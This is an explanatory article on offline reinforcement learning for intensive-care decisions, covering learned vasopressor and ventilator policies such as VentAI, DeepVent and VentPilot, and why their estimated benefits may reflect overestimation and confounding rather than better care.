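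Using a second evaluator is a partial check. *Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU* compared three ways of learning vasopressor doses: imitating doctors, conservative Q-learning, and a method that restricts the learner to treatments similar to those in the records. All three policies gave more vasopressor when blood pressure was low and less when it was high, so they avoided the failure that Jeter and colleagues saw in their rebuild. But estimates from weighted importance sampling and FQE varied substantially, and the confidence intervals for the three methods overlapped. These results don't show which policy was best, or whether learning from outcomes improved on imitation.

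Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, designed a policy with its evaluation in mind. A language model trained to imitate doctors' choices on the grid of 25 treatments reads the patient's measurements as labelled text, and the system draws several candidate treatments from its probabilities. A separate model, trained on outcomes, ranks the candidates, and the system selects the highest-ranked one. Another language model writes an explanation after the treatment is selected, so the explanation cannot influence the dose.

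This design limits how far the advice can move from ordinary practice. If the system draws four candidates, no treatment can become more than four times as likely as it was under imitation. The researchers can also calculate each treatment's exact probability, which importance sampling needs and free text from a language model does not normally provide. On MIMIC-III patients kept out of training, the doubly robust estimate of the policy's value exceeded the estimated value of the doctors' policy by 0.214 (95% confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300), and FQE gave a consistent result.

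The study by Pei and colleagues addresses some of the older objections. It includes imitation as a comparison and uses two evaluators, and its policy needed less trimming of extreme weights than one that simply took the treatment with the highest predicted value. It does not address confounding, because the language model and the outcome model use only the recorded measurements, and agreement between the two evaluators does not fix this. The researchers warn that staying close to imitation does not guarantee enough data for every treatment the system selects.

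A large study outside intensive care shows how convincing such an error can look. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluated policies for drugs that prevent blood clots in a registry of 129,000 stroke patients. The effective sample size for importance sampling was 0.21% of the sample, about a fiftieth of the minimum that the researchers required, so they relied on FQE. With a standard reward, the learned policy appeared slightly better than the doctors (p = 0.048). Adding a reward for an intermediate outcome strengthened the result to p = 0.0002, but the researchers attribute the apparent improvement to confounding, as the title indicates. They also tested the common shortcut of estimating a policy's value from the same Q-values used to choose its treatments. This shortcut is unreliable because the learner tends to choose treatments whose value it overestimates, and it gave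 estimates 5 to 131 times as large as those from FQE.

Ren and Liao instead tested whether a policy responds sensibly when a patient gets worse. The model whose doses fell as lactate rose had the better FQE score, 65.3 compared with 63.4. The margin is small and the ranges around the two scores overlap slightly, but FQE did not flag a response that would worry most doctors. Ren and Liao describe FQE as a measure of how well a model imitates past treatment. Strictly, it estimates the return from the policy, but a policy can score well because it stays close to the records, even when it copies the withdrawal of care.

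A second test lowered the blood pressure values in the data, first alone and then with rising heart rate and lactate, as happens in shock. A sound policy should raise the vasopressor dose faster in the second case. On MIMIC-III, the imitating model responded almost the same way to both cases, and on MIMIC-IV it recommended less vasopressor for shock than for low blood pressure alone. The other model, which does not take past treatments as input and so cannot copy them, responded more strongly to shock in both datasets.

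Their remaining test is less persuasive. It adds random noise to creatinine, which they treat as irrelevant to these doses, and penalizes a model if its recommendations change in response. But creatinine reflects kidney function, which a doctor may well consider when deciding how much fluid to give.

Audits like these can find a dangerous policy that a value estimate misses, and they do not require matching patients. They address the concern of Jeter and colleagues that a policy with a high score might ignore low blood pressure. But because they treat current guidelines as correct, they would fail a policy that was right to depart from them. The AI Clinician's advice to use vasopressors earlier and in more patients is this kind of departure, and only a trial could show that it was right. Ren and Liao accept that passing the audit does not show that patients would do better, and they call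 for prospective testing of any policy that passes.

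## VentAI and DeepVent: ventilator settings learned from records

The first learned ventilation policy predates the AI Clinician and mainly determined when to stop ventilation. In *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Weaning of Mechanical Ventilation*, Prasad, Cheng and colleagues (2017) trained a policy on MIMIC-III to wean patients, which means reducing sedation and support until the breathing tube can come out. Every ten minutes, the policy chooses whether the patient should be on the ventilator and which of four levels of sedation to give. The reward falls with each hour on the ventilator, with unstable vital signs and whenever the tube has to be reinserted, and it rises sharply when the tube is removed successfully.

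Records are a poor guide to the right moment to remove a breathing tube. If a tube came out successfully at noon, the patient was ready by noon but may have been ready hours earlier. Prasad and colleagues also excluded patients who did not leave hospital successfully, reasoning that better weaning would rarely have saved those who died. That may be right for most of them, but a policy trained only on survivors cannot learn that a particular way of weaning is deadly.

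### VentAI

In *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm* (2021), Peine, Hallawa and colleagues presented VentAI, which chooses three ventilator settings (tidal volume, PEEP and FiO₂) every four hours during the first 72 hours of ventilation. The design closely follows the AI Clinician's, and Celi worked on both. The researchers used clustering to sort 44 measurements into 650 states, and set the reward at +100 for survival and −100 for death. They built 500 models, used Q-learning to find a policy for each, and kept the policy with the highest lower confidence bound.

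Peine and colleagues used 11,943 periods of ventilation from MIMIC-III, and another 25,086 from eICU for testing. All the patients were adults who spent at least 24 hours on a ventilator in volume-controlled mode, in which the operator sets the size of each breath. The study excluded patients whose doctors withdrew treatment during the period studied, which removes some comfort-care patients but not those whose doctors withdrew treatment later.

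Each of the three settings is divided into seven ranges, which gives 343 combinations and about 223,000 pairings of state and treatment. The MIMIC-III test set, a fifth of the data, contained 36,225 decisions. A training set three times as large therefore has about one decision for every two pairings, compared with ten per pairing for the AI Clinician. The recommendations are also ranges rather than exact values, and Yousuf, Li and colleagues point out that converting a range back into an exact setting causes another distribution shift (*Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions*, 2025).

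VentAI had an estimated return of 83.3 on MIMIC-III and 84.1 on eICU by weighted importance sampling, compared with 51.1 for doctors. The paper reports a return of 92.0 for the best policy on the MIMIC-III test patients. If taken literally and without discounting, that would mean 4% of patients die, whereas 15.8% of the whole MIMIC-III group died within 90 days.

VentAI's gain depends on which figure is used for the doctors. The 51.1 is a model's estimate of their policy, and VentAI's best policy beats it by 40.9 points. The paper also reports a gain of 20.9 points, about half as large, over the doctors' observed behaviour, which puts the doctors at about 71. That looks like the more realistic baseline, because a mortality of 15.8% corresponds to a return of about 68 before discounting. Peine and colleagues warn against converting returns into exact death rates. They attribute the large effect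 to management that adapts to the whole patient, and not to correct ventilator settings alone, which is hard to accept because the policy controls only three ventilator settings.

VentAI's settings differ from the doctors' mostly in breath size. The shares below are calculated from the counts and percentage changes that Peine and colleagues report for the 36,225 test decisions.

| Setting | Doctors | VentAI |
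|---|---|---|
| Tidal volume 5–7.5 ml/kg | 17% | 52% |
| Tidal volume 7.5–10 ml/kg | 62% | 31% |
| PEEP 0–5 cmH₂O | 45% | 32% |
| PEEP 5–7 cmH₂O | 38% | 49% |
| PEEP 7–9 cmH₂O | 8% | 12% |
| FiO₂ 50–55% | 5% | 12% |
| FiO₂ above 55% | 6% | 3% |

Guidelines recommend smaller breaths, so the largest change is plausible, but it isn't new. The MIMIC-III records run from 2001 to 2012, and Peine and colleagues accept that doctors' settings in a newer database would probably be closer to VentAI's. Part of the estimated gain therefore comes from a practice that clinical trials had already supported.

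VentAI also changed settings more often than doctors did throughout the 72 hours. In two cases in the paper, it recommended 23 changes where doctors made 16, and 25 where they made 5. Both patients, an 82-year-old man and a man with end-stage kidney disease, died. The paper predicts returns of +96 and +98 for them under VentAI's settings, which nobody used. Those returns imply near-certain survival for both men, which is hard to believe.

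Volkers, Smit and Krijthe, in *Reliable Offline Policy Evaluation for Individualized Mechanical Ventilation*, tested how far such estimates can be trusted. They applied VentAI's approach to 7,281 MIMIC-IV patients, with 650 clusters, Q-learning and weighted importance sampling, but their models chose only driving pressure, the difference between plateau pressure and PEEP. Nineteen of their 40 models showed no improvement over the doctors. Two of the 1,457 test patients accounted for 71% of the estimate for one high-scoring policy. Choosing the best of many such models tends to favor one whose few heavily weighted patients happened to survive.

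When Volkers and colleagues penalised policies for departing from doctors' usual practice, the effective sample size rose and the estimated advantage on test patients fell to around zero. This shows that a large estimated gain can disappear once enough patients support the estimate. VentAI controls different settings, so the result does not prove that VentAI is no better than doctors.

They also found a problem with how researchers estimate the doctors' habits for importance sampling. Doctors left the setting unchanged in 53% of the eight-hour steps. A model given the previous setting predicted the next one correctly 61% of the time, compared with 30% for a model without it. VentAI and its successor DeepVent leave the previous setting out of the patient's state.

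### Why a learner overrates settings that nobody tried

Q-learning tends to overestimate returns even when its individual estimates are unbiased. Suppose a patient's true expected return is 50 under each of three PEEP settings, and each estimate is independently 10 points too high or too low with equal chance. The update uses the highest of the three estimates, which is 60 unless all three are low. That happens one time in eight, so the highest estimate averages 57.5, which is 7.5 points above the true value.

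In real records the errors are also unequal, because doctors use some settings far more than others. Say that 501 similar patients received the three settings as follows, and that the one patient on the highest setting survived:

| PEEP | Patients | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cmH₂O | 400 | 50 | 51 |
| 10 cmH₂O | 100 | 50 | 48 |
| 15 cmH₂O | 1 | 50 | 70 |

The learner picks PEEP 15. With a discount factor of 0.95, the target for the previous step becomes 66.5 when it should be 47.5. If the one patient had died, the estimate for PEEP 15 would have been far too low, and the learner would not have picked it. The policy therefore favors settings whose values are overestimated.

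With a learning rate of 0.1, twenty more patients on PEEP 15 with an average result of 50 would bring the estimate down to about 52. But the fixed records contain only one patient on that setting. If they contained none, there would be no data to correct a neural network's estimate for it.

### The conservative penalty

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a remedy that changes what the learner minimises. For a recorded state s in which the doctor gave treatment d, a common form of **conservative Q-learning** (CQL) minimises the average of

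α [ log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, d) ] + ½ [ Q(s, d) − target ]²

The squared term is the ordinary training error, which pulls the Q-value of the doctor's treatment towards the usual Q-learning target. The first part of the penalty, log Σₐ exp Q(s, a), is a smooth version of the maximum and is close to the highest Q-value when one treatment's value is well above the rest. Reducing the penalty therefore lowers the Q-values of the treatments that look best and raises that of the treatment the doctor gave. If these are the same treatment, the two effects nearly cancel. Here α is the weight of the penalty relative to the training error, not the learning rate.

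In the example, if the estimates in the table are the targets and α is 0.1, training lowers the value of PEEP 15 from 70 to about 50.6 and leaves PEEP 5 at about 51.0, so the policy picks PEEP 5. The penalty changes the estimate for PEEP 15 much more because moving it away from its target adds squared error for only one patient, compared with 400 for PEEP 5.

Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, the estimated value of a policy is no higher than its true value. "True" here refers to the process that produced the records, as the recorded states describe it, so the guarantee gives no protection against unmeasured confounders. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, warns that the estimates tend to be much too low, which can lead a learner to reject a good but uncommon setting.

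### DeepVent

Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2022) applied CQL to VentAI's problem in *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their system, DeepVent, also uses MIMIC-III data and chooses among the same 343 combinations of settings every four hours for 72 hours. It replaces VentAI's clusters with a neural network that takes in 36 measurements directly.

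The final reward is +1 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −1 if not. Because a single late reward makes learning slow, Kondrup and colleagues added a reward at each earlier step for improvement in APACHE II, a severity score that rises as measurements move away from healthy values. They removed oxygen fraction and breathing rate from the score so that the policy could not increase its reward simply by choosing normal-looking settings. The formula as printed rewards a rising score, which means deterioration. This is presumably a mistake, since the text describes the opposite and Yu and colleagues subtract the scores in the other order in their later ventilator study.

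The discount factor matters more than the paper suggests. A search over possible values selected 0.75, at which a reward 17 steps away is weighted at less than 1% of its original value. So on the first day of a three-day course, the learner gives almost no weight to survival at 90 days, and APACHE II changes over the next several hours dominate. This fits poorly with the stated aim of long-term survival.

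Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) gave DeepVent a score of 0.743, compared with 0.729 for a version without the intermediate reward. The doctors' score, calculated from their patients' actual results, was 0.502. A policy trained only to imitate the doctors scored 0.572 on FQE. It may score higher than the doctors because it leaves out their unusual decisions, or because FQE somewhat overestimates any policy it evaluates. If FQE does overestimate, up to 0.07 of DeepVent's apparent gain of 0.24 over the doctors does not reflect better treatment.

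To see what the penalty contributed, Kondrup and colleagues trained a double deep Q-network (DDQN) on the same data. A DDQN uses one network to select the next treatment and another to estimate its value, so an overestimate in one is less likely to affect the result. With fixed records, however, both networks learn from the same patients and can make the same mistake. The DDQN often recommended tidal volumes above 15 ml/kg, which doctors rarely used and which can injure the lungs, and its PEEP recommendations were spread across settings up to 15 cmH₂O. DeepVent mostly recommended PEEP between 0 and 5 cmH₂O and tidal volumes between 5 and 7.5 ml/kg, within the 4–8 ml/kg that the researchers took as the usual optimum. The paper says that "most" or "a majority" of recommendations fell in these ranges but gives no percentages.

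FQE also gave the DDQN policy an average value above 1, which is impossible because survival, the best outcome, is worth 1. DeepVent's average value stayed below 1. The impossible values arose because FQE had to extrapolate to the unusual settings that the DDQN chose, although Kondrup and colleagues attribute them to the DDQN itself. FQE may also have overestimated DeepVent's value, even though the estimate was within the possible range.

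To test the models on unusual patients, the researchers selected the roughly one quarter who had at least one measurement in the top or bottom 1% when ventilation began. The DDQN's overestimation got worse in this group, while DeepVent's estimated value and choice of settings barely changed. The researchers conclude that DeepVent is highly reliable. The test is milder than it sounds, because the patients came from the same hospital and many may have had only one unusual measurement. Steady recommendations also aren't clearly good, since an unusual patient may need unusual settings.

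### Safe, or only familiar?

CQL steers a policy away from rare settings, which prevents some gross errors, such as breaths of more than 15 ml/kg. But common settings can also be harmful. Patients in VentAI's Boston data received an average of 8.3 ml/kg, more than guidelines now recommend, and a policy that stayed very close to their doctors' settings would also give breaths that are too large.

VentAI and DeepVent used the same database and the same grid of settings but favored different parts of the grid. VentAI moved away from PEEP below 5 cmH₂O and from oxygen above 55%, while DeepVent mostly recommended PEEP of 5 or less and often chose oxygen above 55%. Peine and colleagues support VentAI's PEEP settings with evidence for higher PEEP in moderate or severe acute respiratory distress syndrome, and Kondrup and colleagues support DeepVent's by citing the usual starting value of 5 and the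 complications of high PEEP. Both ranges are familiar and suit some patients, but a chart of how often a policy uses each setting doesn't show whether it picks the right patients for each one.

A series of familiar settings can also form an unfamiliar course of treatment, as it did for the woman with pneumonia whose PEEP stayed at 8. The penalty does little to address this. As Kumar and colleagues explain, training evaluates actions only in recorded states, so it compares unfamiliar actions in familiar states. Once a policy leads to an unfamiliar state, the network has to extrapolate for every setting, including the common ones. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Mechanical Ventilation Treatment* (2024), which adds uncertainty estimates to a ventilator policy, describes the shift from training data to real use as still largely unaddressed after VentAI and DeepVent.

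### Limiting the policy by rule

Explicit rules can also keep advice within bounds. *Guideline-informed reinforcement learning for mechanical ventilation in critical care* (den Hengst, Otten and colleagues, 2024) encoded ventilation guidelines as a filter that blocks forbidden settings, and applied it either to the finished policy or during learning. Filtering during learning has the advantage of also removing forbidden settings from the maximum in the Q-learning update. Otherwise, the update may overvalue a state because of a later treatment that the policy is not allowed to give.

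On MIMIC-III, both versions chose safe settings more often than the unfiltered policy, though their estimated returns were slightly lower. The safety improvement was largely built in, since "safe" meant following the guidelines in the filter. Adding rewards for reaching the patient measurements that guidelines aim for did not help. The effective sample size was low for all the learned policies, particularly those that always chose the same treatment in a given state, so the estimated returns are weak evidence about survival.

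Dutch researchers tried a looser restriction in 2024, using records of COVID-19 patients from 25 ICUs. Every hour, their policies chose a range for PEEP and a range for FiO₂, and could move each by at most one range. This prevents sudden jumps, but it also rules out a large, immediate increase for a patient who needs one, and the researchers acknowledge that doctors may sometimes do better for this reason. The hourly changes can also add up, so a policy could move from moderate settings to the highest ranges of PEEP and FiO₂ within a few hours.

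The same study shows how much a good score can depend on the reward. The reward combined short-term measures of gas exchange with long-term outcomes, including death and length of stay, and nobody knows the right balance. The researchers therefore trained policies under six different weightings and evaluated each policy under the other five, which they called cross off-policy evaluation. Of 138,240 policies, 17,182 did well under their own reward, but 44% of these did poorly under the others.

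Passing this check is some evidence that a policy does not depend on one arbitrary choice. It does not rule out luck or confounding, because all the evaluations used the same 1,118 admissions, and with so many candidates some will score well by chance. One policy that passed with results in the top tenth was biased against one combination of settings, PEEP of 10–14 cmH₂O with 80–100% oxygen. The researchers found this bias only by looking at the values the model assigned to each setting, and they thought it could rule the model out for clinical use.

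### Predicting from similar patients

FQE and importance sampling both reduce a policy to a score, which gives a doctor little to argue with. Lee, Mahendra and Aswani (2025), in *Matching-Based Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning Applied to Mechanical Ventilation*, instead predict what would happen to a patient's measurements. For a patient in a given state who receives a given setting, their method finds recorded patients in similar states who received similar settings. The prediction for four hours later is an average of what happened to them:

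ŝ′ = Σᵢ Kᵢ s′ᵢ / ( Σᵢ Kᵢ + λ )

Here s′ᵢ is the next recorded state of patient i. The weight Kᵢ is larger for patients closer to the one whose next state is being predicted, and zero beyond a fixed distance. The small constant λ keeps the division stable. The policy then chooses a setting for the predicted state, and the process repeats until the end of the patient's course.

Lee and colleagues also match patients on their risk of death at the start, estimated from ten measurements, to guard against hidden differences between them. This guard is weak because the risk model scored 0.658 on an accuracy scale where 0.5 is guessing, and the risk estimate is not updated as the patient's condition changes. Matching can also fail when a policy departs from past practice. If no recorded patient is close enough, all the weights are zero and the formula has nothing to average.

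The three evaluation methods ranked the same policies differently. FQE scored the neural-network policies trained with CQL above simpler decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no questions that a doctor can read. Importance sampling gave one of the CQL policies a particularly poor score. Matching gave higher scores to policies trained with a penalty for large breaths and high oxygen. Lee and colleagues suggest that this result, though reassuring to a clinician, may partly reflect how matching counts those penalties.

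The detailed predictions are more informative than the rankings. The reward was for raising oxygen saturation when it was below 95%. Without the penalty, one decision tree learned to give at least 60% oxygen in 99% of steps, and in the predictions every patient finished with good saturation. That policy achieves the goal set by the reward, but it is bad medicine because prolonged high oxygen injures the lungs. With the penalty, the same kind of tree never gave high oxygen or large breaths. But among the few patients who finished below 95%, saturation fell by an average of 1.9 points, so the tree may have undertreated patients who needed more aggressive settings.

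Readable rules also let people spot odd criteria that could go unnoticed in a neural network. One tree divided patients by whether the carbon dioxide pressure in their blood was below 19.5 or above 92.1 mmHg. Lee and colleagues note that clinicians work with very different ranges.

### Testing on simulated patients

All these checks rely on predictions from old records. In March 2026, the ventilator study by Yu and colleagues added a test on a simulator of the heart and lungs. The simulator uses equations for airflow, gas exchange and blood flow, and earlier studies had compared it with real patients. The researchers created 98 simulated patients, or "digital twins", whose lung stiffness, airway resistance and blood gases varied within a range calibrated on patients at Aachen University Hospital. A policy chooses settings for a twin, the simulator calculates the response, and the policy chooses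 again.

Their own policy, T-CQL, modifies CQL in two main ways. It uses a transformer, a neural network suited to sequences, to process the patient's recent history as well as the current state. It also strengthens the penalty in states where the network's estimates are uncertain, which should make its recommendations more conservative for unusual patients without making them too conservative for everyone else. The training data covered 11,585 patients on pressure-controlled ventilation, in which the operator sets the pressure of each breath rather than its volume. Yu and colleagues compared T-CQL with doctors, a DDQN, BCQ (a method that restricts the learner to treatments resembling those in the records), and a version of DeepVent for these settings.

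A twin met the safety limits if its blood oxygen pressure was at least 60 mmHg, its carbon dioxide pressure at most 60 mmHg and its peak airway pressure at most 35 cmH₂O. The last column shows how often driving pressure fell from its starting value.

| Policy | FQE score | Safety limits met | Driving pressure reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 0.46 | 43.9% | 37.8% |
| DDQN | excluded | 22.4% | 20.4% |
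| BCQ | 0.63 | 41.8% | 40.8% |
| DeepVent | 0.79 | 34.7% | 33.7% |
| T-CQL | 0.87 | 48.0% | 44.9% |

DeepVent scored much higher than the doctors on FQE but did worse than them in the simulator, where BCQ met the limits more often than DeepVent despite a lower FQE score. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that scores from old records are unreliable, and it is the strongest evidence of this kind for ventilation. However, FQE estimates a return based largely on survival, while the simulator checks gases and pressures, so a policy could in principle be better on one and worse on the other.

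T-CQL's lead over the doctors is small. The percentages correspond to 47 of the 98 twins for T-CQL and 43 for the doctors. The paper's margins of error come from five repeated runs, so they do not show how much the result would change with another set of twins. T-CQL also had an advantage over DeepVent because its reward included driving pressure, which the test measured. It missed at least one limit more than half the time, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the method as "safety-guaranteed".

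A simulator calculates the effect of a ventilator setting from physiology, which avoids the confounding by indication found in records. It can also test a policy in states that records lack because no doctor would have allowed them. If a policy deprives a simulated patient of oxygen, that is a good reason not to use it on real patients, unless the simulator is wrong.

Success in the simulator is harder to interpret. The twins represent breathing and circulation, but a patient on a ventilator may die of an infection or a failing liver, so even accurate predictions of blood gases would not show whether a policy improves survival. If the equations misjudge how much of a collapsed lung reopens at a higher PEEP, a policy can score well because of that error, much as Q-learning can favor an action whose value it has overestimated. More twins from the same equations would repeat the error. Comparing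 the simulator's predictions with real patients' responses to a change in PEEP could reveal it, but only for settings that doctors are willing to use.

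## VentPilot: better outcomes when care resembled the advice

The returns reported for VentAI and DeepVent are estimates for treatment that no patient received. A study of VentPilot, a newer ventilator system, also compared real outcomes. Patients had more days alive and off the ventilator than other patients if their doctors happened to choose settings like those VentPilot would have advised. But nobody had used VentPilot's advice to treat these patients, so differences between the patients, rather than the settings, may explain the result.

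### The study and its two results

Lee and colleagues (not the team behind the matching method) published *Development and Validation of VentPilot* in the Journal of Intensive Care on 1 October 2026. The Laboratory for Intelligent Medical Systems in South Korea, whose head is a co-author, had announced the paper's acceptance in September. Azra Bihorac, whose group works on similar methods, reviewed the study on her site Nonalgorithmic in *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026).

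VentPilot uses offline reinforcement learning on recorded courses of treatment and incorporates the preferences of intensivists (doctors who specialise in intensive care). These preferences can capture things the reward leaves out, such as a reluctance to change a setting that is working, but they are not evidence of which setting saves more lives. They may also affect how often the advice matches ordinary care, because doctors can most easily follow their preferences when the patient's condition allows it.

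The researchers developed VentPilot on 3,002 adults, then tested it on 283 more at Seoul National University Hospital and 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic in the United States. In a weighted comparison, patients whose care more closely resembled its advice had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in the Seoul group and 3.1 more in the Mayo group.

Bihorac notes that the larger difference comes from the smaller group. If ventilator-free days have a standard deviation of 10, and half of each group received care like the advice, the 95% margin of error is about 2.3 days in Seoul and 1.2 at Mayo. Weighting usually widens these margins. On those assumptions, chance could easily produce the gap between 5.0 and 3.1 days, but is unlikely to explain either difference entirely.

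The study also used fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), which favoured VentPilot over the doctors' observed behaviour. The FQE result is in units of the study's reward, so it cannot be compared directly with the 5.0 days. Unlike FQE, the comparison of days uses only treatment that patients received. But both methods rely on the recorded measurements, so the same unrecorded difference in severity could make VentPilot look good in both.

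### Death and duration in one number

Ventilator-free days are usually defined as the days a patient is alive and off invasive ventilation in the 28 days after randomisation, with a score of zero for anyone who dies in that period. *Real-time algorithm-driven ventilation feedback to improve lung-protective ventilation in patients with ARDS*, the protocol for the REALVENT trial of automated feedback on ventilator settings, gives this definition. A patient who comes off the ventilator on day 5 and dies on day 27 therefore scores zero, the same as one who dies on day 2 or one who survives but spends all 28 days on the ventilator.

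The average for a group is the share of patients who survive multiplied by the survivors' average number of free days. Different changes can therefore produce the same gain, as in this invented example:

| | Deaths | Survivors' free days | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30% | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Fewer deaths | 14.5% | 20.0 | 17.1 |
| Shorter ventilation | 30% | 24.4 | 17.1 |
| More deaths, much shorter ventilation | 33% | 25.5 | 17.1 |

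Ventilator-free days rise by 3.1 in each of the last three rows, including the one in which more patients die. A study that reports ventilator-free days should therefore also report deaths separately.

The example also shows how large a gain of 5.0 days would be. If only the death rate changed, it would have to fall from 30% to 5%. If it stayed at 30%, survivors would have to leave the ventilator after less than a day on average, instead of eight. A less extreme combination would be a death rate of 20%, with survivors ventilated for a little over four days on average. Even that would be a remarkable effect for a change in ventilator settings, which is a reason to look for other explanations.

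### Easier patients

The most obvious alternative explanation is that patients who were easier to treat were more likely both to receive care like the advice and to recover. This is a form of confounding by indication. In another invented example, ventilator settings have no effect. Of 200 patients, half are easy to ventilate and average 22 ventilator-free days, and half are hard to ventilate and average 10. Doctors' settings resemble the advice for 80% of the easy patients but 40% of the hard ones, who need unusual settings more often.

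| | Care like the advice | Other care |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80 patients, 22 days | 20 patients, 22 days |
| Hard | 40 patients, 10 days | 60 patients, 10 days |
| All | 120 patients, 18 days | 80 patients, 13 days |

Patients whose care resembled the advice do better by 5.0 days, although following the advice would have helped nobody.

*Ventilatory Parameters and Adjunctive Therapies Associated with ICU Mortality in Severe Pneumonia*, a large retrospective study, tracked ventilator settings and blood gases daily for the first ten days of ventilation. Higher PEEP, steroids and muscle-paralysing drugs were each associated with higher mortality, even after statistical adjustment. The researchers caution that doctors use all three most in the sickest patients. If a system seldom advises high PEEP, the patients whose care differed from its advice will therefore include many of the sickest.

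### What weighting removes

Weighting can correct for recorded differences between patients. In a common form, researchers estimate e, the probability that a patient with given measurements would receive care like the advice. Patients who received such care get a weight of 1/e, and the others get 1/(1 − e). These weights are usually less extreme than those in importance sampling, because each patient has one probability instead of a product over every treatment step.

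In the example, an easy patient whose care resembled the advice gets a weight of 1.25, and a hard one gets 2.5, so the 80 easy patients count as 100 and the 40 hard ones also count as 100. Among patients who received other care, the easy ones get a weight of 5 and the hard ones about 1.67, so each kind again counts as 100. With these weights, both groups average 16 days.

The correction works this well only because the data record exactly which patients are easy and which are hard. If the hospital instead had a severity score that labeled three-quarters of each kind correctly, weighting by that score would reduce the false difference only from 5.0 days to 3.9. With a score that was right for 90% of patients, 2.1 days would remain. A study can therefore adjust for severity and report that the two groups match on every recorded measurement, while much of its result still comes from differences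 in severity.

Bihorac makes the same objection to VentPilot. A doctor may have chosen a setting because of a change that the dataset captured poorly, and care may have matched VentPilot's advice more often in patients who were easier to manage. She asks whether the system has learned to make better decisions or has learned only the circumstances surrounding them. She also considers VentPilot promising enough to study further. Its researchers acknowledge the limits of a retrospective design and call for clinical evaluation of the system's safety, usability and impact.

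### What else would have to be true

Even if the groups were equally ill at the start, agreement can explain recovery only if it came first. Doctors lower the oxygen and pressure when a patient improves, as a sensible policy would advise, but they try settings that a policy may rarely suggest when a patient deteriorates. Recovery can therefore raise an agreement score averaged over the whole time on the ventilator, and weighting by the patient's condition on the first day does not fix this.

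Timing can also mislead when a database records when something happened but not when staff could know about it. *Digital Twins and Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mechanical Circulatory Support Decisions*, a review of advice on devices that support a failing heart, recommends recording the two times separately. If a hospital draws blood at eight and gets the result at ten, but the database files the result under eight, a system tested on that database has the result two hours before the doctor did.

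The settings themselves must also have caused the better outcomes. A team that follows lung-protective guidelines closely may also be quicker to reduce sedation or treat an infection. *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance*, a study of herbal prescriptions for an inflammatory bowel disease, compared patients whose treatment matched a learned policy with other patients. It acknowledges that those whose care matched may just have been better managed in other ways. For the same reason, agreement with doctors is weak evidence that advice is right, and the protocol *Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit (IntelliLung)* explicitly does not treat it as a measure of correctness.

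Finally, the advice has to benefit the patients whose treatment it would change. Their doctors departed from it, sometimes for good reasons, so a setting that suits the 120 patients who already received it may be wrong for the other 80. The average gain across a whole unit would also be smaller than the difference between the groups. If 60% of patients already receive care like the advice, and following it would give each of the others 3.1 more days, the average gain is about 1.2 days per patient.

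### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Researchers can calculate how strong a confounder missing from the data would have to be to explain a result. OVISS, a 2025 study by Kalimouttou and colleagues, is a good example because its main result on deaths resembles VentPilot's. It used reinforcement learning to find when to start vasopressin in septic shock, which is sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors usually give norepinephrine first and may add vasopressin later. OVISS covered more than 14,000 patients and reported an odds ratio for death of 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

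*ABC’S of AI* (Murray, Bauer and colleagues, 2026), a commentary that uses OVISS to teach doctors how to read such studies, describes this ratio as a projected reduction in deaths if the model had guided treatment. That description is too generous, because the ratio compares patients whose vasopressin treatment resembled the learned rule with patients whose treatment differed. VentPilot's figure of 5.0 days has the same weakness.

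Odds ratios exaggerate differences in risk when deaths are common, so the first step is to convert the odds ratio of 0.81 into a risk ratio. A standard approximation is its square root, 0.90, which means that patients whose treatment resembled the rule were about 10% less likely to die. Inverting the risk ratio gives 1.11, the relative risk of death for patients whose treatment differed.

Now suppose that a hidden factor makes death R₁ times as likely and is R₂ times as common among patients whose treatment differed. The largest risk ratio it can create by itself is

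R₁R₂ / (R₁ + R₂ − 1)

The **E-value** is the answer when R₁ and R₂ are equal and the factor is just strong enough to explain the whole result. Setting both to E gives E² / (2E − 1) = 1.11, and solving for E gives

E = 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) ≈ 1.46

This agrees with the 1.46 that Murray and colleagues report. They explain that a confounder associated with both the treatment and the outcome by at least 46% each could fully account for the result.

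The E-value formula gives the worst case, so a confounder that meets the E-value may not explain the whole association. For example, doctors might not yet have drained the source of infection, such as an abscess, in 60% of the patients whose treatment differed from the rule and in 41% of the others. An undrained infection would then be 1.46 times as common in the first group. If it also made death 1.46 times as likely, both associations would meet the E-value, but together they would create a risk ratio of only about 1.07, roughly two-thirds of the excess. They would create the full 1.11 only if every patient whose treatment differed had an undrained infection.

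An E-value has no universal threshold, so readers have to compare it with plausible confounders. The OVISS E-value of 1.46 is not reassuring. Murray and colleagues call it moderate robustness but add that relatively small unobserved differences could influence the results. The data lacked the first antibiotics, bacterial culture results, whether doctors had controlled the source of infection, and the use of other vasopressors. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* lists source control and antibiotic decisions among the gaps in its own data, so these gaps are not unique to OVISS. Several weaker confounders can also act together.

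The same calculation for the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect, 0.91, gives an E-value of only 1.27. A confounder of that strength could be enough to make the result statistically indistinguishable from no effect. However, the square-root approximation is most accurate when about half the patients die. If 30% of the comparison group died, an odds ratio of 0.81 would correspond to a risk ratio of 0.86 and an E-value of 1.60.

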